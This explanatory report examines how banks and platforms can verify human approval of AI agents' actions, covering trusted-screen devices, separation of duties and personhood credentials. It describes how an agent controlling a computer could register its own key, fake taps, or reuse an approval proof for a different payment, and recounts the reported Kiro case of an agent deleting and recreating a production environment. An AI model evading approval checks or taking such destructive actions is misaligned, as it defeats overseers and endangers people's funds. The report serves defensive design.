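| Wultra Talisman token | Trusted and private | Trusted buttons and keypad | Attested | Yes |
| Countersign phone app | Trusted if the operating system is intact, but other apps may read it | Trusted fingerprint or face sensor | Attested | Yes |

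The security key's failure may be surprising, since security specialists often recommend such keys as the best protection against stolen passwords. They work well for that purpose because a key signs only for the website that registered it. But when a person uses a key to approve an action, the touch conveys only a yes, and without a trusted screen the agent chooses which action that yes approves. In the terms of the theorem, the channel from the human to the device becomes insecure even though the touch is genuine.

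Adding a screen to the key fixes this without a new standard. The Talisman, a USB token that banks give to their customers, uses the same passkey protocol as a screenless key. The bank writes the details of the action into the passkey challenge. The token displays them and signs only after the user enters a PIN on its keypad.

Push apps fail at registration. In the strictest configuration of Duo Mobile, an approval app from the network company Cisco, the user reads the request on a phone and confirms with a fingerprint. But the user registers the phone with an activation code that appears on the computer, and an agent that reads the code first can register its own key. The bank gets no attestation that would distinguish the agent's key from one on the user's phone. A bank that trusted Duo to check the phone, show the exact text and report honestly could do much better, at least on Android.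 It would still have to rely on Duo's report that the bookkeeper agreed, with no signature to show anyone else.

Ledger sells its hardware wallets to people who hold cryptocurrency, and the apps it ships do not make them general approval devices. Someone would have to write an app that displays the bank's request and signs it with an attested key. Of the devices in the comparison, only the Talisman meets both conditions as sold, and customers can get one only if their bank or employer issues it.

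### Countersign, a prototype for ordinary phones

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign, an approval app for Android phones and iPhones, to avoid needing special hardware. The core of each app is only about 150 lines of code, and the service needs about 800 more.

Countersign uses approval by message. The app shows the request, the user presents a fingerprint or face, and the phone signs the exact text on the screen. The app requires a biometric because software can imitate a tap. Agents commonly operate other apps through the accessibility functions that phones provide for people who cannot use a touchscreen. The biometric sensor sends its readings directly to secure hardware, so an agent cannot fake a reading through those functions.

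The screen is the weaker part. Ordinary phone software draws it, and the secure hardware registers only that a fingerprint matched, not what the screen showed. Countersign therefore has to give the bank evidence that the app is genuine and that the phone's operating system is intact.

On Android, Google supplies signed evidence that the phone is a certified model with unmodified system software and that the app matches the version in Google's store. A separate certificate shows that the signing key is stored in secure hardware and works only after a biometric check. The app also blocks other apps from drawing over the approval screen.

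Apple's evidence is more limited. It confirms that a genuine copy of the app is running on a genuine Apple device, but it doesn't show whether someone has jailbroken the device, that is, removed the operating system's built-in restrictions. Apple's attested key also can't require a face or fingerprint, so Countersign creates a second key that does and signs it with the attested key. The bank then has to rely on the app's statement that the second key requires a biometric, which could be false on a jailbroken phone.

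Countersign shows that current phones have nearly everything the theorem requires. Existing push apps could add most of it, and Countersign's designers urge vendors to offer such a mode.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Android once had a better answer to the problem of the screen, called Protected Confirmation. Phones running Android 9 or later could support this feature, which drew the approval prompt from a protected area of the processor instead of from the ordinary operating system. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes the prompt as reliable even if an attacker has taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system.

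An app passed this protected area a short question, such as whether Ashlyn wants to send 500 dollars to Jordan. If the user accepted, the phone produced a record of the text it had displayed, and the app signed the record with a key that worked only for confirmed messages. Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* also required manufacturers to ensure that no component controlled by the kernel could send a signal on the wire to a physical confirmation button.

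According to Android's guide for app developers, when the answer arrived, the service had to check the signature, the attestation and a flag showing that the key required trusted confirmation, and then make sure that the request was new. It also had to read the payment from the text of the prompt. An app could attach extra data for the service's own use, but the user never saw that data. A service that took the amount from it could have treated an approval of 500 dollars as an approval of 5,000.

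Few app developers adopted the feature. Android engineers marked it as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. In the code change, they explained that every manufacturer had to write and maintain its own display software for the protected area, with no shared version to copy. App developers had turned to keys that require a fingerprint or PIN, which the engineers considered less secure but more widely available. Android engineers later reversed the change, calling it an accidental partial deprecation. The reversal does not seem to have revived the feature, since Breckenridge and colleagues still describe it as deprecated in late 2026 and ask phone makers to bring it back or offer an equivalent.

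The most secure display reached ordinary phones, but too few companies had a reason to pay for it, and the first view could face the same problem again. Agents that spend money may give more companies a reason to pay, but in 2026 neither Android nor iOS offers app developers a replacement for that display.

### Separate flags for permission and approval

Most agents cannot stop for a fingerprint at every step. The property company might let its agent pay routine bills on its own and ask the bookkeeper only about large transfers. A bank's records should then distinguish payments made under a standing permission from those a person has looked at.

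Ganesan (2026) proposes a way to do this in *Agent Authenticator*, which gives the agent its own signing keys, one for each service, in secure hardware. A separate program holds the keys and decides when to use them, so the language model can request a signature but cannot access the keys. At the start, a person uses a passkey to sign a *mandate*, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.

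Each request then carries two flags in place of the passkey's flags for presence and verification. The first, mb, means the agent is acting within its mandate. The second, ha, means a human approved this specific action. A 900-dollar payment to the plumber might have only mb. For the 40,000-dollar transfer, the program would send a summary to the bookkeeper's phone, and the bookkeeper's passkey would sign a hash that covers the action, the service and its one-time challenge. The bank would check that signature before accepting the ha flag, so the agent could not turn the flag on by itself.

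This is a clear improvement on a log that lists both payments as "approved", but it keeps the gap in passkeys. The bookkeeper's passkey signs a hash, and the ha flag does not show that the summary on the phone matched that hash. The design includes a scale from 0 to 3 for how well hardware protects the *agent's* keys, but for the approver it only recommends a passkey that stays on one device. Its threat model also excludes attackers with administrator access to a developer's computer, whereas Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent has complete control of the machine.

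Ganesan has not yet built a full version. The security argument is informal, with no proof comparable to Theorem 7. The two flags would be useful even if the rest of the design changed, and a service could combine them with a device that has a trusted screen.

### Where a trusted device stops helping

A phone-based approval depends on Apple or Google. Their certificates support all of the phone's attestations about its app and keys, and new users cannot register while the companies' attestation servers are down. A hardware wallet also depends on its manufacturer, but only when the manufacturer sets up the device. A small business already trusts Apple or Google with its phones, so using them for approvals may require little additional trust. That additional trust might matter more to a government agency that wants to oversee agents made by Google.

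Attestation also describes a phone only at one moment. On an iPhone, Countersign's evidence dates from registration, so it would not reveal an attacker who took over the system a month later. On Android, the app requests fresh evidence with every approval, but Android checks its system software only when the phone starts. An attacker who breaks in after that can go unnoticed until the next restart, and could show the bookkeeper one transfer while the phone signs another. Breaking into a phone's kernel is much harder than reading an inbox, and most agents will never attempt it. The risk grows if people run the agent on the same phone they use for approvals, because the agent is then already on the device it is not supposed to reach.

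If nobody can copy the key, the bookkeeper can no longer approve anything after losing the phone. Countersign has no recovery procedure yet, and Breckenridge and colleagues note that any procedure would have to repeat something like the original registration. Commercial apps usually fall back on text messages, passcodes or a backup. If the bank let customers register a new phone with a link sent by email, an agent with access to the inbox could register its own key, however secure the old phone was.

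The same weakness exists when the bank first registers a phone and must find out whose it is. The theorem assumes the bank already knows. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest registering the phone before the agent gains control of the computer, or having the phone collect biometric information and share it with the bank.

The model contains only one human, so it cannot represent the difference between an approver and an operator. If the owner of the property company installs Countersign on the phone registered in the bookkeeper's name and approves the transfer with the owner's own fingerprint, the approval is valid by the paper's definition because a human saw the transfer and agreed to it.

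## Second view: name the approver and forbid self-approval

A trusted device cannot show that someone other than the owner approved the 40,000-dollar transfer, so supporters of the second view want the bank to identify both who started it and who approved it. The bank would keep a list of named approvers and reject any approval from the party that made the request. Auditors applied this rule, called separation of duties, to cheques and payrolls long before AI agents existed.

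### The case for a second person

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes separation of duties as control AC-5. An organisation first identifies the duties that different people should hold, then sets its system permissions to match. This is meant to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". An employee who can both prepare and approve payments can steal alone. If someone else has to approve them, the employee needs a partner to steal, and that person may refuse or report the attempt.

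NIST also warns that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at all of them together. For an agent, the owner's power to instruct it appears in its settings and the power to approve transfers appears in the bank's records, so neither system alone shows that one person has both.

A stricter control, AC-3(2) Dual Authorization, requires two authorised people to approve a command before the system runs it. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response. For example, an agent that has to shut a valve at a water plant may not be able to wait for a second approval.

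NIST's access rules already cover "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits AI agents, although NIST did not write these controls specifically for them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes a plan to adapt the catalogue to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems.

AC-5 leaves a gap for small organisations because it lets them divide duties among "different individuals or roles", and one person can hold two roles. The owner of the property company might be both its purchasing manager and its treasurer, so the bank needs two individuals, not just two roles, to protect the tenants' deposits.

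### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, after an AI agent made changes that no second person had to approve. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

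The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally require one.

Amazon disputed the story, blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. An AWS spokesperson gave Reuters the same explanation, The Standard reported. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

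The two accounts conflict over whether AI was to blame, but they are closer on approval, since in both, one engineer's permissions were enough to cause the interruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". After the outage, it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers depend on.

Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. But it asks the developer who is using it. That developer may catch the agent's mistakes, but no second person can catch the developer's own mistakes. Developers also don't always check AI-assisted code. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, in which only 48% always did so before committing it.

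The outage is evidence that a company can have a second-person rule and still not apply it to its agents. Peer review might not have prevented the outage, since a colleague could have approved the same change. The case also doesn't test how to verify approvers, because nobody has suggested that an engineer posed as a second person.

### Two approvals for one wire transfer

Schrock's proposal, part of the EMILIA Protocol, shows in detail how a service could enforce the rule when an agent starts the action. In the example of the $2.4 million wire transfer, the agent is called agent-recon-7, and company policy requires two approvers for wires over $100,000. The July 2026 draft ties each approval to the exact transfer and sets rules about which approvals count and for how long.

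The timing in the example runs as follows:

1. At 17:21:04 the agent requests the transfer.
2. One second later, the approval software issues the document that the first approver, Jordan Chen, has to sign. It expires at 17:36:05.
3. Chen signs at 17:24:40. The second approver also has to sign before the deadline.
4. At 17:25:02 the software records the authorization as used.

Each document contains a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, which the system accepts only once. If the agent presented the finished approval again at 17:30, the bank would have to reject it even though the fifteen minutes were not over. The approver also signs refusals, which are just as final. The agent could presumably file a new request for the same transfer, but the company would still have the signed refusal.

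Each approver also signs a hash of the policy, which ties the signature to that exact version. If someone changes the policy to require only one approval after Chen has signed, Chen's signature doesn't count under the new version, so it can't authorize the transfer by itself. A bank that receives one signature when the policy requires two has to refuse the transfer.

The separation of duties itself comes down to three comparisons. Let i be the identifier of the initiator, the party that proposed the action, and let a₁ and a₂ be the identifiers of the approvers. The rule requires

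a₁ ≠ i, a₂ ≠ i and a₁ ≠ a₂.

Schrock checked this part of the design with Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for states that break its rules. One of the properties that passed is *NoHumanFillsTwoSlots*. However, the models do not cover the directory that links identifiers to people, so the property fails if one person has two identifiers.

The protection this rule gives also depends on who checks it. Schrock defines three classes of deployment. In the strongest, the bank verifies the approvals before it pays. In the middle class, separate software stands between the agent and the bank account, but an operator who controls its code can bypass it. The weakest class produces records but blocks nothing. Only the strongest class is enough for the tenants' deposits, since the owner may control everything on the company's side.

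### When the agent counts as the initiator

Schrock defines the initiator as the entity that proposes the action, "typically an AI agent or automated process". In the wire example, the initiator is agent-recon-7. The ban on self-approval therefore stops the agent from approving its own transfer, but it does not stop the person who deployed the agent from doing so.

If the property company's owner typed the 40,000-dollar transfer into the bank's website, the owner would be the initiator, and the bank would reject the owner's approval. If the owner instead tells the agent to prepare the same transfer, the agent is the initiator. The owner can then approve it under their own name, without a false account, even though they are still approving their own request.

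A careful company could avoid this by leaving the owner off the policy's list of permitted approvers. Schrock's format allows that, but whoever writes the policy has to know who operates the agent, and the owner of a small company probably writes the policy too.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to software tools, separates the agent from a human in much the same way. It requires that the agent's credentials never be enough to approve a high-risk change. Someone has to approve the change through a separate administrative interface, and the log records that person as the "operator". This is a sound defence against an agent that has gone wrong, but the rule as stated requires only different credentials, and the person who set up the agent may hold both sets.

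*ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that agents rely on. In its stricter mode, whoever writes a version cannot publish it, even if they are also a senior reviewer. The server enforces this rule, so changing the user interface would not bypass it. But the rule compares "principals", the identities the system recognises. If an agent with its own identity drafts a document on someone's instructions, that person is a different principal and could publish the draft.

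Security advice for agents can widen this gap. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends giving every agent its own identity and blocking it from taking on a human's role. The advice is good, because otherwise a log can't show whether a person or an agent made a change. The Financial Times described the opposite arrangement in the Kiro case. But a simple test for self-approval no longer catches the operator once the agent has its own identity. If the agent had shared its owner's identity, the owner's approval would have carried the same identifier as the request, and the bank would have rejected it.

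The answer is to keep the identities separate and record the link between them. In one method AWS describes, the agent's access token identifies the agent in one field and the user it acts for in another, called *onBehalfOf*. A bank could then compare the approver with both.

### GitHub's rule for people who give Copilot a task

GitHub, which hosts software projects, already applies a rule of this kind to its coding agent, Copilot. When a developer asks Copilot to fix a bug, Copilot writes the change and submits it as a pull request, a proposal that others can review before it becomes part of the project. Many projects require at least one approval before they accept a pull request.

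An earlier version of GitHub's guide states the rule most clearly. If you ask Copilot to create a pull request, you can approve it, but your approval does not count toward the required number, and someone else must approve. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* keeps the rule in shorter form and requires another reviewer's approval before anyone can merge the change.

Schrock's three comparisons would allow the developer to approve the change, because Copilot proposed it. GitHub instead treats the person who gave Copilot the task as if they had written the code. This prevents an honest developer from approving work they requested, which they might otherwise do without careful review. The rule is easy for GitHub to apply because Copilot runs on GitHub's own systems, where the company can see which account made the request. A bank that receives a transfer from an agent on someone else's computer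 can't see who made the request.

The rule establishes only that a different account approved, so a developer with two accounts, both with permission to review the project, could give Copilot the task from one and approve its work from the other. The project's administrators also decide whether to require approvals, and the rule has no effect if they don't.

It can also be hard to say who gave the agent its task. GitHub lets people with write access to a project ask Copilot for changes by mentioning it in a comment. Suppose Ana asks Copilot for a new login page, and Ben, the reviewer, tells it to rewrite the password check. Ben has now instructed the agent too, and the part he asked for may have had no independent review. Neither version of the guide explains whether Ben's approval would still count.

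A second person's approval may also come too late, because it protects the merge and a harmful automated workflow could do damage before then. GitHub can run workflows, such as tests, on a pull request, and some have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until someone clicks a button to approve them. GitHub advises checking the changes first, particularly any to the workflow files, but mentions no requirement that a second person click the button. A project can also let the workflows run with no human involved.

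### Identifying the operator

The bank needs a test that compares people instead of accounts. Let E be the set of people who operate the agent, and let person(a) be the human behind approver identifier a. For a transfer that needs two approvals, the bank wants

person(a₁) ∉ E, person(a₂) ∉ E and person(a₁) ≠ person(a₂).

If the owner's consent may count as one of the two approvals, as it does for the deposits, the bank can drop the first condition and keep the others. Either way, the bank has to get E and person(a) from another source, because a signature supplies neither.

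*Authenticated delegation*, the proposal by South and colleagues for linking an agent to the user it acts for, could supply part of E. It extends OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, and would work like this for the property company:

1. The owner signs in to an identity provider, which issues a token with information about the owner.
2. The owner registers the agent with the same provider. A second token describes the agent.
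3. The owner signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
4. The agent presents the delegation token to the bank, which checks it with the identity provider.

The bank now knows that the owner authorised this agent, so it can reject the owner as the second approver. Schrock's format has an optional field that can refer to such a delegation, and the approver's signature covers that field. Schrock warns that the field is only a claim, so the bank would still have to verify the delegation. The ban on self-approval also applies only to the initiator, so the bank would have to add its own rule to exclude whoever signed the delegation.

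The result is only as reliable as the link between the token and a human. South and colleagues would accept several kinds of link, including an email account, a stronger digital identity or an account within an organisation. An email account may be enough to let an agent read a calendar, but it is poor evidence for ruling out self-approval. The owner could open a new account in a few minutes, authorise the agent from it, and then approve the agent's actions under their real name. A bank that checks the approver's identity carefully but accepts any email address for the operator therefore can't reliably tell whether the two are the same person.

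The person who signs the delegation may not be the only one in charge. If the owner asks a junior employee to set up the agent, only the employee's name goes on the token. When a company is the operator, the bank therefore needs a list of people to exclude as approvers. The list would have to include whoever signed the delegation, anyone who can change the agent's instructions or tools, anyone who holds its passwords or administers the computer it runs on, and anyone who can order those people to make changes.

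At a large company, there could be dozens of people who can influence the agent, some of them outside contractors. An engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions in the morning and gives up access at noon should not approve the resulting transfer in the afternoon, but a list of people with current access would miss that engineer. The bank needs to know who could influence the agent at any time from the last change to its instructions until the transfer.

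Small companies have the opposite problem. Suppose the property company has only the owner and the bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper also maintains the agent's list of regular payees. If the bank excludes both, nobody inside the company can give the second approval, so it would have to bring in an outside accountant. A more lenient bank might let the bookkeeper approve transfers to anyone who isn't on that list. This compromise would be reasonable for plumbers' bills but less so for the deposits.

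The company will usually write the list, and it can leave people off. An honest company has good reason to make the list accurate, since it wants protection from careless staff, but a bank guarding against the company itself needs another source, such as access records from the firm that hosts the agent.

### Who controls the directory

The other half of the comparison, person(a), depends on enrolment, when someone adds an approver's name and key to the system. Schrock leaves enrolment to an *approver directory*. Each entry contains an approver's identifier, public key, roles, dates of validity and a label for who holds the private key. The system relies on whoever maintains the directory to ensure that a key belongs to the real Jordan Chen.

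Schrock recognises that if the company running the approval software also controls the directory, it could enrol its own key under Chen's name, even though it couldn't forge Chen's signature. Schrock calls this "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it". The draft therefore requires a key controlled by the customer's organisation to sign the directory. If the software company runs the directory on the customer's behalf, a second party must also sign every new entry, which can be an administrator at the customer or a group of existing approvers. Without these safeguards, a bank should treat the approval as only the software company's word.

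These rules protect a customer from its software supplier, but they do not protect the tenants from the property company, because in that case the customer is the operator. The owner would hold the organisation's directory key and could validly sign an entry for a bookkeeper who knows nothing about it. Asking existing approvers to confirm new ones would not help much, because the owner could enrol the first few identities and use them to vouch for the rest.

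To protect the tenants, someone outside the company should control the directory. The bank is an obvious choice, since it already has to decide whose approval to accept. It would enrol the bookkeeper directly instead of relying on the owner for the bookkeeper's name, phone number or email address. This is more work for the bank, and a company that deals with five banks might have to enrol its approvers five times.

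The reference software also lags behind the specification. As of the July draft, it did not downgrade approvals from a directory that the software company alone had signed. Schrock discloses this as one of three required features that the software lacked. A bank that installed the software without reading that list might wrongly believe it had this protection.

A simple calculation shows why enrolment deserves so much attention. Let s be the chance that the second approver is really the operator under another name, and let q be the chance that a genuine second person approves a bad transfer. If the operator always approves, a bad transfer goes through with probability

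s + (1 − s)·q.

If s is 10% and q is 5%, the result is 14.5%. Making the genuine reviewers perfect would lower it only to 10%, while eliminating false enrolments would lower it to 5%. These numbers are invented, and s may be far smaller across all of a bank's customers. But an owner who plans to take the deposits will set up the false account in advance, so s is highest in the cases where the second approval matters most.

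### Checking that a name belongs to a person

Identity proofing is the usual defence against false enrolment. NIST lists it among the controls that help enforce separation of duties (AC-5). Under NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4), the checker first works out which unique person the applicant claims to be, then confirms that the documents and details are genuine, and finally verifies that the applicant is that person. The highest of the three assurance levels requires an attended on-site session and biometric collection.

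For the property company, the step that matters is the last one, in which the bank has to compare the passport with the face of whoever is enrolling. Confirming that the passport is genuine would not expose the owner's scheme, because the bookkeeper has a real passport. An employer may well have a copy of it on file, along with the bookkeeper's address and date of birth. At a branch, however, the owner would have to pass for the bookkeeper in front of a member of staff.

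Many services do this check remotely, by asking the applicant to photograph a document and record a short video of their face. The owner could try to pass the check with a deepfake, which is a synthetic image, video or audio recording of a real person. The owner could play a fake video of the bookkeeper on a screen in front of the phone's camera, or use an injection attack, in which software feeds the video directly to the checking service as if it came from the camera. A test that looks for glare or the edge of a display can't detect an injection attack, because the camera never records a screen.

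The guidelines address both kinds of attack, with requirements for detecting forged media and for gaining confidence that the video comes from a genuine camera. Device evidence, such as Countersign collects from phones, could help against injected video but not against a convincing fake on a screen. The choice between remote and in-person checks therefore depends on what the approver can release. A remote check may be proportionate for someone who approves office supplies. For someone who guards tenants' deposits, one visit to a branch is a small burden, and the bank could also call the bookkeeper on a number it obtained independently of the owner.

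Proofing must also cover changes after enrolment. If the bank checks the bookkeeper's face at a branch but later accepts a replacement phone based on an email from the company, the owner can report the first phone lost and get a replacement. No check at enrolment can stop the real bookkeeper from later giving the owner the phone and its PIN.

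## Third view: prove that approver and operator are two people without naming them

A service can rule out self-approval if it knows that the operator and the approver are different people, even if it doesn't know who they are. The third view is that they should prove this and reveal nothing else. This could help GitHub, whose rule against self-approval misses a developer who uses a second account to approve their own work. Checking everyone's passport would catch the developer, but some programmers contribute under pseudonyms and want to keep their legal names private. A proof that both accounts belong to one person would also catch the developer, without naming anyone.

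*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for such proofs. The 32 researchers, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere, were mainly worried about fake accounts, which AI was making cheaper to run and harder to tell from real ones. They propose a digital credential that relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or forge advanced cryptography. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The holder can use a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

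### Why somebody has to count the people

The property company's owner carried out a small Sybil attack by opening an account in the bookkeeper's name. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as several to gain influence over a system. Most are much larger. In 2017, for example, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation, according to Adler and colleagues.

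In 2002, John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, analysed the attack in a network that has no central authority and whose members know one another only through messages. Members could ask each newcomer to solve a hard puzzle, since a single computer can solve only so many at once. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve ten puzzles and pose as ten newcomers. If newcomers don't have to solve their puzzles at the same time, the attacker can solve them one by one and pose as any number. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers also fails once the attacker controls enough members. Douceur concluded that without a central authority one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all members having nearly equal resources.

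Personhood credentials therefore need an issuer that can check that each person enrolls only once. Adler and colleagues say an issuer can rely on existing documents such as passports, measure part of the body such as the iris, or ask people it already trusts to vouch for others. Vouching can be good evidence that someone exists, but weaker evidence that they haven't already enrolled through a different circle of friends.

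### From a passport to a pseudonym

Suppose the bookkeeper gets a credential from an issuer that relies on passports. In the design that Adler and colleagues sketch, enrolment and use could work like this:

1. The bookkeeper shows the issuer a passport. The issuer checks that it is genuine and that nobody has enrolled with it before.
2. The bookkeeper's phone creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
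3. The issuer marks the passport number as used, but does not record which key on the list belongs to it.
4. Later, a service asks whether the bookkeeper is a real person. The phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the phone holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list.
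5. The phone also computes a pseudonym from the private key and the name of the service. The proof covers this calculation too, so the phone cannot send an invented pseudonym.

Cryptographers call this kind of pseudonym a nullifier. The idea comes from digital cash, where it stopped people from spending the same coin twice. The phone produces the same pseudonym whenever the bookkeeper returns to the same service, so the service recognises it, but the phone produces an unrelated one for another service. Neither service can work out the key from a pseudonym.

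How well this hides the approver depends on how many people could have produced the proof. If the issuer's list has a million keys, the proof alone shows only that the approver is one of a million people. But a bank could still guess who approves transfers for a company with two employees.

### A test for two different people

A service could use these pseudonyms to check that the approver and the operator are different people. The test below is an illustration, not a proposal by Adler and colleagues. They describe the reverse case, in which a website looks for matching pseudonyms to discover that several agents work for the same person, such as a buyer who sends fake bidders to an auction. For an approval, the bank needs the pseudonyms to differ.

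Let c be an identifier that the bank assigns to the agent, let H be a hash function, and let s_op and s_ap be the private keys of the operator and the approver. Their phones compute

N_op = H(s_op, c) and N_ap = H(s_ap, c).

The operator sends N_op to the bank when registering the agent, along with a proof that it comes from a valid credential. The approver sends N_ap and a similar proof with each approval. The bank accepts the approval only if both proofs are valid and

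N_op ≠ N_ap.

If the owner is both operator and approver, both phones hash the same key with the same identifier. The results match, so the bank rejects the transfer. If the bookkeeper approves, the keys differ, so the hashes almost certainly differ.

The bank has to choose c itself. Otherwise the owner could register with one identifier and approve with another, producing two pseudonyms for one person. The approver's proof also has to cover the exact transfer, or the agent could attach the proof to a different transfer.

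Personhood credentials would also strengthen delegation tokens, which are weak evidence of who the operator is when they are based on an email account. South and colleagues suggest combining the two. Registering the agent with the owner's credential would rule the owner out as approver, because the owner could not easily get a second credential from a careful issuer.

The test is only valid if the operator and approver have credentials from the same issuer, the issuer never gives anyone two, and each credential stays with its holder. Someone who rents or sells a credential breaks the last condition. Several other arrangements would also mislead the bank:

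| Who registers the agent | Who approves | Pseudonyms | The bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | The owner, with the same credential | Same | Rejects, correctly |
| The owner | The bookkeeper | Different | Accepts, correctly |
| The owner, with a credential from one issuer | The owner, with a credential from another issuer | Different | Accepts, wrongly |
| The owner | The owner, after replacing a "lost" credential | Different | Accepts, wrongly |
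| A junior employee, on the owner's orders | The owner | Different | Accepts, wrongly |

### Two issuers, or one replacement

Adler and colleagues want several issuers. A single issuer would gain a great deal of power, and people who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. They accept that if a service recognises three issuers, someone could open three accounts there. This is a reasonable compromise against fake accounts, because three do far less damage than a hundred. But an agent's operator needs only two identities to approve their own transfer, so a limit of three would not stop them.

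The bank could fix this by requiring the operator and approver to use the same issuer. An owner with credentials from issuers A and B would then have to use A twice or B twice, and the pseudonyms would match either way. The bank could still recognise both issuers, but the bookkeeper would have to enrol with whichever one the owner chose. If that issuer scans irises, the bookkeeper would have to accept a scan or give up approving.

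Adler and colleagues suggest that if two issuers rely on the same state identity card, they might also coordinate by privately checking whether someone has already used the card with the other issuer.

Replacing a lost credential creates a similar problem with a single issuer. Suppose the owner registers the agent, reports the credential lost and gets a new one with a new private key. The owner's new pseudonym will not match the one in the bank's files. If the issuer protected the owner's privacy by not recording who held which key, it cannot tell which old key to cancel, so the owner may end up with two working credentials. Adler and colleagues discuss this conflict between privacy and recovery, and suggest making credentials expire quickly, which would limit how long the old one stays useful.

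The bank could protect itself further by using a fresh identifier in place of the agent's for each transfer and asking both people for a new proof. Someone with only one valid credential could not then produce two different pseudonyms for the same transfer. This would also improve privacy, because the bank could not use the pseudonyms to link one approval to the next. But the operator would have to take part in every such transfer, which removes much of the convenience of having an agent. That might be acceptable for a few large transfers of tenants' deposits, but not for routine bills.

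### When the operator is a company

A company cannot hold a personhood credential. If the property company is the operator, the people who control the agent have to register separately. If E is again the set of people who operate the agent, and s_e is the private key of person e, the bank would check that

N_ap ≠ H(s_e, c) for every e in E.

As with named approvers, the company could leave people off the list, and anonymity makes this harder to catch. A bank that knew the names could compare them with the public register of company directors or the hosting firm's access records, but it cannot look up a pseudonym in either.

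Anonymity can also hide an exchange of favours. Suppose two property owners agree to approve each other's transfers. Each agent has its own identifier, so each owner has one pseudonym as an operator and an unrelated one as an approver, and the bank sees what look like four different people. If the bank used the same identifier for all its customers' agents, it would see two pseudonyms that keep approving each other's transfers, but it could also follow each person's approvals across every company they work for.

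### World's credentials for people and their agents

In July 2024, World, then called Worldcoin, announced 6 million sign-ups, making it the largest system of this kind in the figures Adler and colleagues collected. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. The government of British Columbia was also issuing a related credential.

Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, develops World's technology. Its spherical device, the Orb, scans a person's iris and creates a credential called a World ID. In June, Fortune (2025) reported plans to bring Orbs to British high streets and shopping centres, and later to let people operate them without staff, like cash machines.

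World expanded the system in April 2026. People had used World ID more than 450 million times, according to a press release carried by Business Wire. The new version gives each person an account that can have several keys and that they can recover after losing a device. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), services can choose among three levels of check: a selfie, a government identity document or an iris scan. A bank that wanted to confirm that the approver and operator are two people would have to choose carefully, since Adler and colleagues warn that AI can fake a selfie.

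Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reported that in March World also launched AgentKit, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their identity to an agent. The agent can then show a website that a real person is behind it without naming that person. A later version works with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Unchained described a trial in which World offered 500 hats to verified people, whose agents found the shop and placed the orders. Each person could get only one hat, however many agents they sent. The shop was checking for one person behind several agents, whereas the approval test checks that the approver and the operator are two people.

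AgentKit shows that an agent has a human behind it, which is useful to a shop, but a bank can't use it to check whether a second human approved a transfer. World has separate tools for approval. It worked with Vercel, which makes software for web developers, on a way for an agent to wait for a verified person's consent. AiNews also describes a planned Okta product called Human Principal. Outside developers have begun to build on World's system too. One plug-in listed on ClawHub pauses an agent's tools until a World-backed proof arrives, although its beta version depended on unreleased features of the agent software.

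### What World's approval package proves

Worldcoin's *Human in the loop* is the guide to World's approval package for developers. It illustrates the process with an agent that books flights:

1. The user chats with the agent and asks for a flight.
2. Before booking, the agent calls an approval tool and gives it a written summary of the action.
3. The package pauses the agent and sends the user's browser a request, which includes a string of text called an action. By default, this is the identifier of the agent's call to the tool.
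4. The user completes a World ID check, and the browser returns the proof.
5. The package asks World's server to verify the proof, and the agent continues with the booking.

World's documentation and its critics disagree about what the proof shows. According to the guide, the action string cryptographically ties the proof to "this specific approval rather than some other one". *How World ID’s Biggest Upgrade Replaces Device Trust With Human Continuity* also describes the tool as proof that a unique human approved a specific action.

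Breckenridge and colleagues examined the released package and found that the agent writes the description shown in World's app, and that the proof does not cover this description. The package also does not check that the returned proof is for the action it requested. An agent could therefore collect a genuine proof for one payment and make a different payment, and the proof would show only that a verified person had agreed to something.

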